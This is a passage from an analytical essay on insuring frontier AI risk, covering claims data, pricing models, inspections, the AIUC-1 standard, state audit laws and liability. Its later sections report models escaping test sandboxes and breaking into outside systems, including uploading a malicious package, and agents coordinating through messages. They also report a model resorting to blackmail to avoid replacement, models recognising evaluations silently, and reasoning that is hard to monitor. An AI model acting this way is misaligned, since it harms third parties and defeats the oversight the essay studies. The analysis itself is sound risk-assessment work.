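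The amount sought in a lawsuit may also be far from the amount paid. Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes a suit in which Wolf River Electric, an American solar installer, seeks at least $110 million from Google over allegedly false claims about the company in Google's AI search summaries. An underwriter needs to know what such cases finally cost, but many defendants settle in private. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement is public partly because it resolved a class action, and a judge has to approve such settlements.

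Insurers know what they paid on a claim, but often don't know whether AI was involved. The German insurer Allianz found that businesses rank AI as their second biggest risk, yet AI isn't among the top 20 causes of loss in its claims data. Most AI losses are recorded under other labels, such as cyber or product liability, and most insurers have no system for finding them. Rosanes cites a survey by the broker Gallagher in which one in five insurance professionals said their customers had already had losses linked to AI.

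Some losses are hard to classify even with the full claim file. In one case Allianz handled, a large retailer's supply platform failed for reasons unrelated to AI. The retailer used AI on that platform to forecast sales and run its warehouses. After the failure, staff had to go back to paper, picked the wrong products and fell behind. Allianz now calls this an AI-dependency loss and is building a system to track AI claims by cause.

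Allianz is tracking AI claims worth millions of euros. It thinks some cases could each cost the industry about $100 million, such as a truck crash in which a driver-assistance system allegedly missed a vehicle.

Mandatory reports should eventually help. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and New York will require reports within 72 hours from January 2027. Developers must report these incidents even if the press never learns of them. But California's definition mostly covers incidents that kill or injure someone, plus some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. California also keeps the reports confidential and will publish only anonymous summaries, starting in 2027, so an insurer that wants the details will have to ask its customers for them.

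| Source | Number of losses | Size | Exposure | Safety measures in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident databases | Only those in the news | Seldom | No | Seldom |
| Court cases | Only those that led to a lawsuit | Often the sum claimed, sometimes the sum paid | No | Sometimes, in evidence |
| Insurers' claims | Only insured losses, often under another label | Yes | Partly, from policy records | Sometimes, from applications |
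| Reports to the state | Only the most serious incidents | Not necessarily | No | Perhaps, but confidential |

### Many small losses and no catastrophes

These gaps should shrink for routine losses. Wrong answers, discrimination and copyright claims happen often enough that an insurer with a few thousand customers could learn roughly what they cost. Insurers can also start with small policies and adjust the price as claims arrive, which Trout says is how they usually enter a new market.

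He thinks that approach fails for catastrophes, because the first claim might ruin the insurer. A model might shut down a power grid, for example, or help someone make a weapon that kills thousands of people. No frontier model is known to have caused a loss like this.

A record of zero still contains some information, and the formula used earlier for sprinkler failures shows how much. Suppose five developers have each operated for four years without a catastrophe. That makes 20 developer-years, and the highest annual rate that fits the record at 95% confidence is:

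*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

At that rate, each developer would cause a catastrophe about every seven years, and the chance that at least one of the five would do so in any given year would be 53%. Few people think the risk is that high, but the clean record alone can't rule it out. Lowering the upper bound to 1% a year per developer would take about 60 years without a catastrophe from any of the five. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same from year to year, which is plainly wrong for AI.

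Small AI losses don't help insurers much in estimating the risk of large ones. Small and large mill fires usually started the same way, so an insurer that studied 205 minor fires learned something about the major ones. But an insurer would learn almost nothing about the risk of a biological attack from a thousand copyright claims.

### Why AI is harder to learn about than mill fires

Frontier developers replace or alter their models every few months, and each change can add new abilities or faults, whereas a Grinnell sprinkler head sold in 1882 was still the same in 1887. If only the last six months of experience apply to current models, the five developers have 2.5 developer-years between them, and the ceiling on the annual rate rises from 14% to 70%. For this reason, Trout and colleagues expect traditional actuarial models to perform poorly.

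Mill fires were also mostly independent, whereas a single AI model serves millions of people. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss. Its expected loss is $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will usually see between four and 16 claims a year and hardly ever more than 20. If instead the only danger is a fault in a model that all the companies share, it will see no claims in 99 years out of 100 and 1,000 claims in the other. The expected loss is the same, but with the shared model the insurer might collect decades of data and conclude that there was no risk.

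Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*. They consider dependence on a few shared models the only really new obstacle to insuring AI. AIUC's report includes a hypothetical scenario in which one severe event causes about $100 billion in direct losses.

In an earlier analysis, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classed 51% of reported incidents as intentional. Unlike fires, people who misuse AI study its safeguards and, like the hackers who surprised cyber insurers, can change their methods. A safeguard may therefore work less well than it did last year. These people may also move to a rival's model, which would cut the first developer's losses and perhaps justify its discount without making the public any safer.

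Finally, when a mill burned down, everyone knew who bore the loss, and the policy paid for the damage. When an AI agent causes harm, the business that used it may blame the developer, and the developer may reply that the business set it up badly or gave it too much access. A Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misled, but that decision doesn't settle what developers owe. Trout notes that the supply of liability insurance depends on law that is stable or changes predictably. After a new ruling, the same accident might cost an insurer ten times as much, and its old claims data would be misleading.

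Insurers don't have to wait for good data, since Lane offered his first sprinkler discount with almost none. But he risked only a share of one mill at a time, and he soon learned from real fires whether he was right. An insurer that guesses wrong about an AI catastrophe may not find out for decades, and may then have to pay its whole policy limit at once.

### Testing models instead of waiting

George Parmelee set fire to sheds in Bolton to demonstrate sprinklers without waiting for mills to burn. AI developers do something similar when they test a model for dangerous abilities and behaviour before release. The next section is about whether insurers could make such tests a condition of cover.

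Tests are most useful for comparisons. Woodbury's steam tests gave insurers a reason to prefer Grinnell's fast-acting sprinkler head even though they didn't know how often mills caught fire. Similarly, an insurer could compare how often the same set of attacks succeeds against two models.

Turning a test result into an expected loss is much harder. Suppose testers try 300 different tricks to get past a model's safeguards and none works. If real attacks were a random sample of the same kind, the formula would give an upper limit of about 1% on their success rate. But a million attempts at that rate would still produce 10,000 successes, and real attackers will look for tricks that the testers missed.

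Tests also don't show how often a dangerous situation will come up. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4 model had resorted to blackmail in a made-up scenario where it was about to be replaced. An insurer learns from this that the model can behave that way, but not whether any customer will put it in such a position. CyberCube, which sells risk models to insurers, says AI can also do harm through a wrong answer, even when it works as designed and nobody attacks it. Tests aimed only at misuse would miss those losses.

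### Building a price from causes

A causal risk model puts test results together with other estimates. Insurers already use such models for earthquakes, terrorism and nuclear accidents, although Trout admits that they are speculative when data are scarce. This made-up example estimates how often a developer would have to pay for a large attack that used its model:

| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year to use the model in a large attack | 20 |
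| Share that get past the safeguards | 10% |
| Share of those in which the model's help makes the difference | 5% |
| Share of those attacks that succeed | 10% |
| Chance that a court holds the developer liable | 50% |

Multiplying these gives 0.005 such losses a year, or one every 200 years. If each attack used up the whole limit of a $1 billion policy, the expected loss would be $5 million a year.

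The expected loss is $160 million if each estimate is half its true value, and about $156,000 if each is twice its true value. The errors would probably partly cancel, but five fairly small ones can produce a thousandfold range of prices. Nuclear plants had far better engineering data, yet the accident rates implied by the government's causal model and by insurers' premiums differed by a factor of fifty.

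The model is more useful for estimating the percentage by which a safety measure reduces expected loss. If stronger safeguards cut the second figure from 10% to 5%, the expected loss halves, whatever the other four figures are. That could justify a percentage discount on this part of the premium even if nobody knows the right premium. But the discount is justified only if the other four figures stay the same. If attackers tried twice as often, for example, the expected loss would not fall.

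### Forecasts and prices so far

Such a model would still need numbers from someone, and experts disagree about them. In a 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI specialist gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a disaster that killed at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median forecaster with a strong record on other questions gave about 2%. Those forecasts are now old, and a disaster of that size would be far more than any insurer could pay for. But a sixfold difference in the estimated probability of a loss would also change the expected loss sixfold.

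Insurers' own guesses are more directly useful. People in the industry told Trout that a few large insurers might cover a frontier developer's catastrophic risks for up to a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly price of about 6% to 10% of the policy limit. For $300 million of cover, that is $18 million to $30 million a year. Cyber cover typically costs no more than 0.5% of the limit, and nuclear liability cover costs even less.

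If the premium covered only expected losses, a price of 6% to 10% would imply a full payout every 10 to 17 years on average. The insurers probably don't expect catastrophes that often. As with the early nuclear premiums, part of the price is a margin for not knowing the odds, so it isn't a forecast of losses. The price is also an informal estimate from conversations, and no insurer has committed to it.

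Recent research has concentrated on smaller and more frequent losses. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) propose pricing the risk of AI agents one episode at a time. An episode is one customer's task and the record of the steps the agent took. A busy agent may carry out thousands of tasks a month, so the insurer would soon have a measure of exposure. This method suits losses such as a wrongly deleted database, but it won't show how often an agent causes a disaster that isn't in the records yet.

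*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) goes as far as a premium, in a simulation of companies that adopt AI. The simulated insurer starts from recent average losses and from losses in bad conditions, then adjusts them for the company's AI supplier and how much it depends on AI. It adds expenses and applies a multiplier of 2.95 to cover costs such as capital. For extreme losses there is a further factor:

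1 + (12 × 0.13) = 2.56

The 12 is how much the simulation magnifies losses above a catastrophic threshold, and the 0.13 is the share of that effect included in the price. Another setting, 3.35, converts an agent's simulated task losses into company losses. These settings are assumptions, and the study varies some of them, such as the 2.95, which it varies between 2.65 and 3.25. The simulation can help explore how companies might respond to insurance, but an underwriter couldn't use it to set a real premium.

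### Models that broke out of their tests

In 2026 insurers got some evidence from accidents outside the laboratory, including the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and attacked other companies' systems, with no reported damage. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered real companies' systems during tests.

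Anthropic published the most detailed account, a September 2026 assessment of four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake left the models connected to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they did.

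These are near misses, events that could have caused a large loss but didn't, and underwriters can learn from them. An inspector could look for the same configuration mistake at other developers. The models' behaviour shows that telling a model it is in a simulation is a poor substitute for disconnecting it. Because several developers had similar accidents within a few months, an insurer that covers all of them shouldn't treat their risks as independent.

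Near misses can also go into a causal model. American nuclear regulators study serious equipment failures and estimate how likely each one was to go on to damage the reactor's core. The equivalent for AI would be:

Catastrophes per year = near misses per year × chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe

The developers' disclosures give a minimum number of intrusions, but not the number of tests they ran. Four intrusions in a thousand tests would be alarming, and four in ten million much less so. The factory mutuals' count of leaking sprinklers was more useful because the mutuals knew how many plants had replied.

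The second number is even less certain. Ten intrusions without serious damage would still be consistent with a 26% chance of serious damage from the next one. Cybersecurity tests are also unusual because the testers ask the model to break into systems. An intrusion in one is weak evidence of how often the same model would attack someone while handling a customer's invoices.

An insurer could ask developers for the missing details, such as how many tests they ran, how long each intrusion lasted before someone noticed, and what it cost the other company to clean up. It would have to use the answers carefully, because a developer whose premium rises whenever it reports a near miss has a reason to look less closely, and the developer that reports the most may simply have the best monitoring. As with cyber breaches, fear of lawsuits may also keep the details secret, since a developer that describes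 how its model broke into another company may give that company evidence against it.

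## Which AI safety measures could an insurer inspect and reward?

Sprinklers were unusually easy for insurers to reward because they were physical parts with one job, releasing water when the air around them got hot. Engineers could test a batch of sprinkler heads with steam and then repeat the test. The insurers' rules set the head spacing and pipe size, and a surveyor at the mill could see whether the valve was open.

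No AI safety measure has all of these advantages, though some come closer than others:

| Measure | What an outsider could check | What the check could miss | When the result goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | Who can reach the weights, and whether files can leave the computers that hold them | A dishonest employee, or a software flaw that nobody has found | Within months, as attackers improve |
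| Testing for dangerous capabilities | How each model scores on the same tests | Abilities that the testers failed to bring out | With each new model |
| Safeguards against misuse | How many of a fixed set of attacks get through | Attacks that aren't in the set | When someone finds a new trick |
| Monitoring of agents | Whether a monitor runs on every job and catches planted cases | Reasoning that the model doesn't write down | With each new model |
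| Limits on what agents may access | Whether an agent can reach the internet or other systems | Unknown software flaws | With any change to software or settings |
| Incident response | How quickly staff act in a drill | Whether they would recognise an unfamiliar problem | When staff or procedures change |
| Staged release | Who can use the model | What the model does inside the company | When general release begins |

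### Weights and sandboxes

The security of model weights is among the easier measures to inspect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort that began in April. Anthropic cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. An inspector could count the people and accounts that still have standing access, and test the block by trying to send a file out of a cluster.

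Limits on outgoing traffic slow the theft of model weights because the files are very large. If the weights take up a terabyte, a thief who can send out only one megabyte a second would need more than 11 days to copy them, which gives someone time to notice. The right size for a discount is harder to determine, because Anthropic gives no count of thefts prevented and a theft that nobody noticed wouldn't appear in any record.

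Developers limit what an agent can reach by running it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. A sandbox should also be easy to inspect, but in 2026 the obvious check sometimes didn't happen. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, the test machines had live internet access, and Anthropic says that neither it nor the company running the tests knew. Trying to open a web page would have revealed the access. Anthropic now wants its testing partners to check the settings before every evaluation. It also wants the model to try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.

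Anthropic's July review also included a measure of exposure, which AI incident reports usually lack. It covered 141,006 test runs, six of which reached real systems, or about one in 23,500. The rate was presumably higher among runs with an open internet connection.

OpenAI's sandboxes failed in a way that an inspector would have struggled to foresee. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach an online server that supplied software packages. Although OpenAI had tested the sandbox, the agents got out through flaws in the server that nobody had known about. OpenAI finished rebuilding the server on 8 July, and the agents were back on the internet the same day.

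### Tests that a model may recognise

Testing a model for dangerous capabilities makes it safer only if the developer acts on the results. The tests can also cause accidents. The break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere happened during cybersecurity tests in which the testers had reduced the models' safeguards to see what the models could do. Rewarding more testing could encourage the activity that led to these accidents, so an insurer would also have to inspect the test environments.

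An inspector could check whether a developer has confirmed that every task in its tests has a solution. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm this, which takes little effort. According to OpenAI's account, agents that couldn't solve their tasks went looking for answers elsewhere. The main test involved 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved before the incident. Those 198 were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board during the break-in.

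Developers also test for misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what they intended. Anthropic admits that its audits before release did not indicate misalignment as severe as the break-ins revealed. It has since added a test that gives the model a task with no permitted solution.

A sprinkler head opens at the same temperature in a laboratory as in a mill, but an insurer can't assume that an AI model's good behaviour in a test will carry over to ordinary work, because the model may behave differently when it detects a test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic used it while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model's internal activity represented the situation as an evaluation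 but its output didn't mention this.

### Attacking the safeguards

Safeguards against misuse include classifiers, programs that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Outsiders can test classifiers by attacking them. American and British government bodies have done this for Anthropic, which says their work materially improved its security.

The results of such tests soon become outdated. Anthropic used to rely partly on a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find ways past its safeguards. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method that could find as many weaknesses in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers as its hundreds of bounty hunters combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company reached the goal in October with an automated system.

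Anthropic made that comparison itself, but if the comparison is right, a safeguard's survival against attacks by hundreds of people is no longer very reassuring, because criminals or hostile states could build automated attackers too. An insurer that tested safeguards would have to keep retesting them with the best methods available.

### Monitors that weren't running

A monitor is a program that reads an agent's actions, and often its written reasoning, and raises an alarm if something looks wrong. OpenAI had monitors on most of its internal coding agents, but they didn't run on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

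That estimate probably overstates how well the monitor would catch future incidents. It refers to the current system, after OpenAI had improved its monitor using what it learned from this incident, and the next incident may look different.

Gaps in monitoring can matter more than the quality of the monitor. Suppose a monitor runs on 95% of jobs and catches 90% of the escape attempts in those jobs. If attempts are spread evenly across all jobs, it catches about 86% of them. If half of them happen in the 5% of jobs without a monitor, it catches only 45%. An insurer could use the developer's records to check which jobs were monitored. For example, OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in evaluations or reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. An auditor could check compliance against a list of jobs.

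OpenAI also measured the effect of its ordinary safeguards, the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get. With these in place, its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during the hacking test could fall more than 100-fold. But OpenAI designed the measurement after the incident, for one set of hacking tasks, so an insurer couldn't use it to justify a 99% discount on a whole policy.

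Monitors that read written reasoning may become less useful. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The British government's AI Security Institute also warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

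Tools that read a model's internal activity could help, and Anthropic already uses them in some of its monitors. But in December 2026 Lindsey, writing for the team that develops these tools, said they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team has good reason to favour its own tools, so this admission is credible. For now, an insurer could reasonably treat the tools as a backup to other monitoring.

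### Alarms and delayed releases

Monitoring helps only if someone responds. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a cybersecurity tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. OpenAI says that as early as late May, one of its teams had noticed agents leaving messages for each other and using the internet without permission. The people who dealt with the damaged server in July didn't know how serious this was, and the tests resumed.

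OpenAI has since set a clearer rule for the most severe alerts, under which staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An insurer could test this by planting an alert and timing the response.

A drill would be less useful for finding out whether staff make good decisions, because staff could do very well in a speed test and still misjudge a warning. For example, Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so the flawed environments stayed in use for longer than they should have.

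Staged release means giving a model to a small group of users before everyone else, or holding it back altogether. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that safety and security could keep up. An insurer could verify such a pause more easily than any other measure here, by trying to buy access.

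Delaying a model's general release reduces the number of people who can misuse it, but nobody can count the attacks this prevents. A delay also does nothing about accidents inside the company. OpenAI, for example, never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. Early users may also get a more dangerous version of a model. Anthropic's partners, for instance, use Claude Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards that come with the company's generally released models.

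### What AIUC-1 certifies

An insurer doesn't have to design all of these inspections itself. It could use an existing standard, such as AIUC-1. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* counts more than 50 requirements, covering security, safety, reliability, accountability, privacy and harm to society. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), from the first firm that AIUC approved as an auditor, describes a process that usually takes four to eight weeks:

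1. AIUC looks for gaps in the customer's policies and safeguards.
2. AIUC helps the customer to fill them.
3. AIUC attacks the agent to see whether it leaks data, invents facts or uses its tools unsafely.
4. An outside auditor compares the evidence with the standard.

AIUC issues the certificate and repeats the technical tests every quarter. The outside audit is annual. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* also offers an audit of the customer's policies and controls, so Schellman is not the only auditor. Since June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a computer security non-profit, has included AIUC-1 certificates in its public registry.

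Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, compares AIUC's financial interest in passing customers to that of the credit rating agencies, which took money from the companies they rated and gave some of them inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Unlike those agencies, AIUC could lose money on claims if it passed careless customers, but how strongly that would deter it depends on its share of each loss.

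The standard also doesn't define an AI agent, so the customer decides which of its systems to certify and which tools and data to include. The customer chooses the auditor too. An insurer would need to read the audit report to check whether the certified agent is the one it is insuring.

AIUC-1 was made for products that use AI models. According to Schellman, it assesses particular agents at work, while other standards deal with how a whole organisation manages AI. A frontier developer could presumably get a certificate for an agent it sells. But that audit wouldn't cover how the developer protects its weights or runs its internal tests, and the Hugging Face break-in started in an internal test.

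### What state laws require

State laws regulate the developers themselves. California requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework explaining, among other things, how they assess catastrophic risks, protect the weights of unreleased models and respond to safety incidents. New York will require published frameworks from January 2027. Neither state requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

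Illinois will require an audit every year from January 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor must have technical expertise in frontier AI safety. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published. The law also sets rules on conflicts of interest and on publishing the auditor's report.

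These audits could be very useful to an insurer because a developer in Illinois can't avoid them by changing insurers. Cyber insurers, by contrast, avoided thorough inspections partly because they feared losing customers to less demanding rivals.

But the auditor has a narrower job than an underwriter. The law firm Latham & Watkins says the auditor assesses whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's requirements. DLA Piper (2026) quotes wording that limits the audit to the section on safety frameworks. Either way, the auditor mainly checks whether the developer has kept its own promises. An auditor might well have passed OpenAI in early 2026 if the company had promised "appropriate monitoring", but would have failed it if it had promised a monitor on every test.

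The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes this objection to several recent proposals for private bodies to certify AI developers, and argues that insurers would judge risks more carefully because their own capital is at stake. The Illinois rules may keep out auditors with other ties to a developer, but even an honest auditor would want the developer to hire them again the next year.

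### Rewarding paperwork

An insurer can check certificates and frameworks at little cost, but a company that gets a discount for a document has a reason to produce it as cheaply as it can. Trout lists box-checking among the main objections to regulation by insurance, and it was a weakness of cyber insurers' questionnaires. According to Zeltser, documentation alone can satisfy some of AIUC-1's requirements on safety and harm to society.

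In June 2026, a month before its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI would probably have done well on an insurer's questionnaire. It could truthfully have said that it had monitors, a sandbox it had tested and a plan for responding to safety incidents.

One reply is that fire insurers also started with crude rules and improved them as they learned from new installations and fires. Trout and colleagues give the example of electricity, where insurers funded Underwriters' Laboratories to study its new fire hazards, write standards and certify products.

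AI developers have started to learn from accidents in a similar way. In Anthropic's July incidents, the testers had wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access. Anthropic thinks this may have led the model to doubt that the systems it found were real. Anthropic now tells testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead, a rule few people would have thought of before the incidents.

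So the reply is fairly convincing for accidents that are frequent and not too damaging. It is weaker for catastrophes, which are too rare to expose a bad rule quickly, and for deliberate misuse, because attackers can read a published standard and look for what it leaves out.

An insurer could rely less on paperwork by staging its own incidents. With the developer's permission, it could plant a harmless escape attempt in an ordinary test run without telling the staff on duty. The test would show whether the sandbox holds, whether the monitor raises an alarm and how quickly someone stops the run. George Parmelee's fires in Bolton tested a whole installation in much the same way, but the insurer would have to repeat its test for every major new model.

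## Would a lower premium change what a frontier developer does?

If an insurer offered a developer 30% off its premium for passing inspections, the effect would depend partly on whose losses the policy covers. A mill's insurer paid for the mill's own fire losses, whoever was at fault. A developer's liability insurer covers other people's losses and pays only if those people can make the developer pay, and it can only give a discount on claims it expects.

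### What an injured person has to prove

Most American claims for accidental injury rest on negligence, which means a failure to take reasonable care. Say a criminal uses an AI model to write malicious software, the software shuts down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. To win damages from the developer, the family would generally have to prove four things:

1. The developer owed the patient a duty of care, although the two had no dealings with each other.
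2. It took less care than a reasonable developer would have.
3. The patient would probably have lived if it had taken more care, and the connection is close enough for a court to hold it responsible.
4. The family suffered a kind of loss that courts compensate.

The third step would probably be the hardest. The criminal may have used several models, plus software he bought from another criminal. Courts also often excuse a careless company when its carelessness led to harm only through someone else's deliberate crime, unless the company should have foreseen that crime. A developer that tests its models for this kind of misuse would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen it.

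Under strict liability, the family could skip the second step. American courts apply strict liability to some defective products and to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting. Whether it covers AI models is largely unsettled.

In theory, a negligence rule can give a company as much reason to take care as strict liability does. Under a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent. But courts often judge companies by normal industry practice instead.

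Take a made-up precaution that costs $30 million a year and cuts the expected harm to strangers from $100 million to $40 million. This is what the developer would expect to pay each year, assuming that a negligent company owes damages only for the harm the precaution would have prevented:

| Rule | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $100 million | $70 million |
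| Negligence, by Hand's formula | $60 million | $30 million |
| Negligence, if no other developer takes the precaution | $0 | $30 million |

In the last row, the developer saves money by doing nothing. Its insurer has no reason to offer a discount, because it wouldn't have to pay for those accidents.

### Harm that never becomes a claim

Under current law, a developer would probably pay nothing for some harms. Trout thinks developers are unlikely to be liable for many of the harms that could arise when large numbers of AI agents interact, because it would be hard to show who caused them. For example, if trading agents from a dozen companies together set off a market crash, an investor might never find out whose agent to blame.

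Purely financial losses are another gap in liability. If someone used a model to help shut down a power grid, a person injured in the blackout might have a claim. But American courts often reject negligence claims from strangers who lost only money, such as shopkeepers who had to close for the day.

Governments also pay for some of the damage, through emergency services and aid to victims. Trout looked briefly at the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill and found that the companies responsible relied on the government's emergency response, even if they eventually paid for it. A government that considered AI vital to national security might also help a developer recover by giving it cheap loans or contracts.

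Human extinction would leave nobody to make a claim, and Trout calls it obviously uninsurable. He expects precautions against smaller catastrophes to reduce the risk of extinction too, to the extent that both have the same causes.

Even if a claim succeeds, the insurer may not have to pay it. Trout is almost certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. Policies also limit what the insurer pays for a single mistake. If that limit is $5 million and one data breach leads to 50 lawsuits, the insurer pays at most $5 million for all 50 combined.

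All of this reduces the discount an insurer can afford. Suppose a safety measure prevents $100 million of expected harm a year. If courts would make the developer pay for 40% of that harm, and the policy covers half of what the developer owes, the measure saves the insurer $20 million a year. The insurer saves nothing from preventing the other $80 million of harm, just as a home insurer saves nothing from the lives that sprinklers save.

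### When the damages exceed what the company can pay

A developer may also be judgment-proof. Trout tests this by asking how a $20 billion claim would affect each company. He chose $20 billion because he thinks it is about the most any company can insure commercially. The largest single policies he found, such as those for airlines, are in the low billions, and a few companies hold several such policies. OpenAI's reported maximum coverage of $300 million is 1.5% of his figure.

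Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each survive a $20 billion claim, since their net assets and yearly revenues are in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't. Most of their value is in algorithms and skilled staff. Creditors would find the algorithms hard to sell, and in California, where much of the industry works, companies can't stop their staff from leaving for a competitor.

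OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge. Trout thought they might survive a disaster if investors put in more money afterward, but he couldn't tell whether investors would.

His figures for Anthropic are out of date. He put its revenue at about $2 billion a year, but it took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. At that pace, $20 billion is a little over seven months' revenue. Much of that money goes on computing power and staff, so Anthropic couldn't pay it all out, but investors would have far more reason to rescue the company than they did in 2025. AIUC's hypothetical $100 billion disaster would cost about three years' revenue.

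In another made-up example, a developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, all of which it would legally owe. It could pay $20 billion itself. A safety measure would halve the chance. If the insurer charges exactly its expected loss, the developer saves this much a year by adopting the measure:

| Developer's liability cover | Yearly saving from the measure |
|---|---|
| None | $10 million |
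| $1 billion | $10.5 million |
| $20 billion | $20 million |

The measure is worth $50 million a year to the public. Even the largest policy Trout thinks possible gives the developer an incentive to adopt it worth less than half that amount, and a $1 billion policy gives it almost none.

Trout was surprised to conclude that judgment-proofness isn't the main problem with developers' incentives. He doubts that OpenAI's Sam Altman or xAI's Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of a major accident. He thinks competition and overconfidence influence them at least as much. He may well be right, which would weaken the case for premium discounts. Unlike a cash reserve, a discount rewards a particular safety measure, but a $30 million discount seems unlikely to change developers' behavior if a $20 billion reserve wouldn't.

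### What a 30% discount is worth

Real insurers would charge much more than the expected loss. For AI catastrophes, Trout expects them to refuse cover, narrow it with exclusions, or charge a premium of more than 10% of the policy limit. Premiums for technology errors and omissions insurance, which pays when a company's faulty technology costs a customer money, are typically 0.3% to 3% of the limit.

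The table applies these rates, and those for ordinary cyber cover, to a $1 billion policy. The last column shows how long Anthropic would take to bring in the amount of the discount at its revenue for the first half of 2026, about $90 million a day.

| Rate | Yearly premium | 30% discount | Anthropic's revenue over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (cheapest cyber) | $500,000 | $150,000 | 2.4 minutes |
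| 0.5% (dearest ordinary cyber) | $5 million | $1.5 million | 24 minutes |
| 3% (dearest errors and omissions) | $30 million | $9 million | 2.4 hours |
| 10% (AI catastrophes) | $100 million | $30 million | 8 hours |

These sums are only illustrative. No insurer has published a 30% discount of this kind. Trout talked to insurers and doubts that the market would supply much more than $500 million of catastrophe cover.

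A 30% discount is probably generous too. Suppose only $40 million of the $100 million premium covers expected losses, and the rest covers expenses and a margin for the insurer's uncertainty about the odds. A measure that halves the risk then justifies a discount of $20 million, or 20%. If the measure also reduced that uncertainty, the insurer could lower its margin and offer a larger discount.

Still, $30 million a year could employ thirty safety researchers at $1 million each, or help pay for better monitoring and more secure test environments. If a developer was already close to doing these things, the discount might persuade it to go ahead.

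The discount is much less likely to cover the cost of delaying a release. Anthropic takes in about $2.7 billion a month. If a new model would raise that by 5%, and half of the extra revenue would be profit, releasing it a month late would cost about $68 million, more than twice the discount. The discount would cover a month's delay only if the model added less than about 2.2% to revenue.

A developer can also lose customers permanently during a delay, which matters a lot to investors betting on growth. Trout's 2025 figures put Anthropic's valuation at about 30 times its yearly revenue and OpenAI's at about 75 times. At 30 times revenue, permanently losing $20 million in yearly sales lowers a company's value by $600 million. A permanent discount of $30 million a year is worth the same amount at 5% interest. $20 million is now about 0.06% of Anthropic's yearly sales.

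The discount would matter if policies were much larger. At a premium of 10% of cover, a $20 billion policy would cost $2 billion a year, and a 30% discount would save $600 million, almost nine times the cost of the month's delay in the example. But no developer is known to have close to that much cover, and insurers seem unwilling to sell it.

### Customers, refusals and boards

Insurance might influence developers in ways that don't depend on the premium. Trout says that developers practically need general liability and cyber policies to sell AI to large companies. Losing 1% of sales for lack of these policies would cost a company with Anthropic's revenue $326 million a year, more than ten times the discount.

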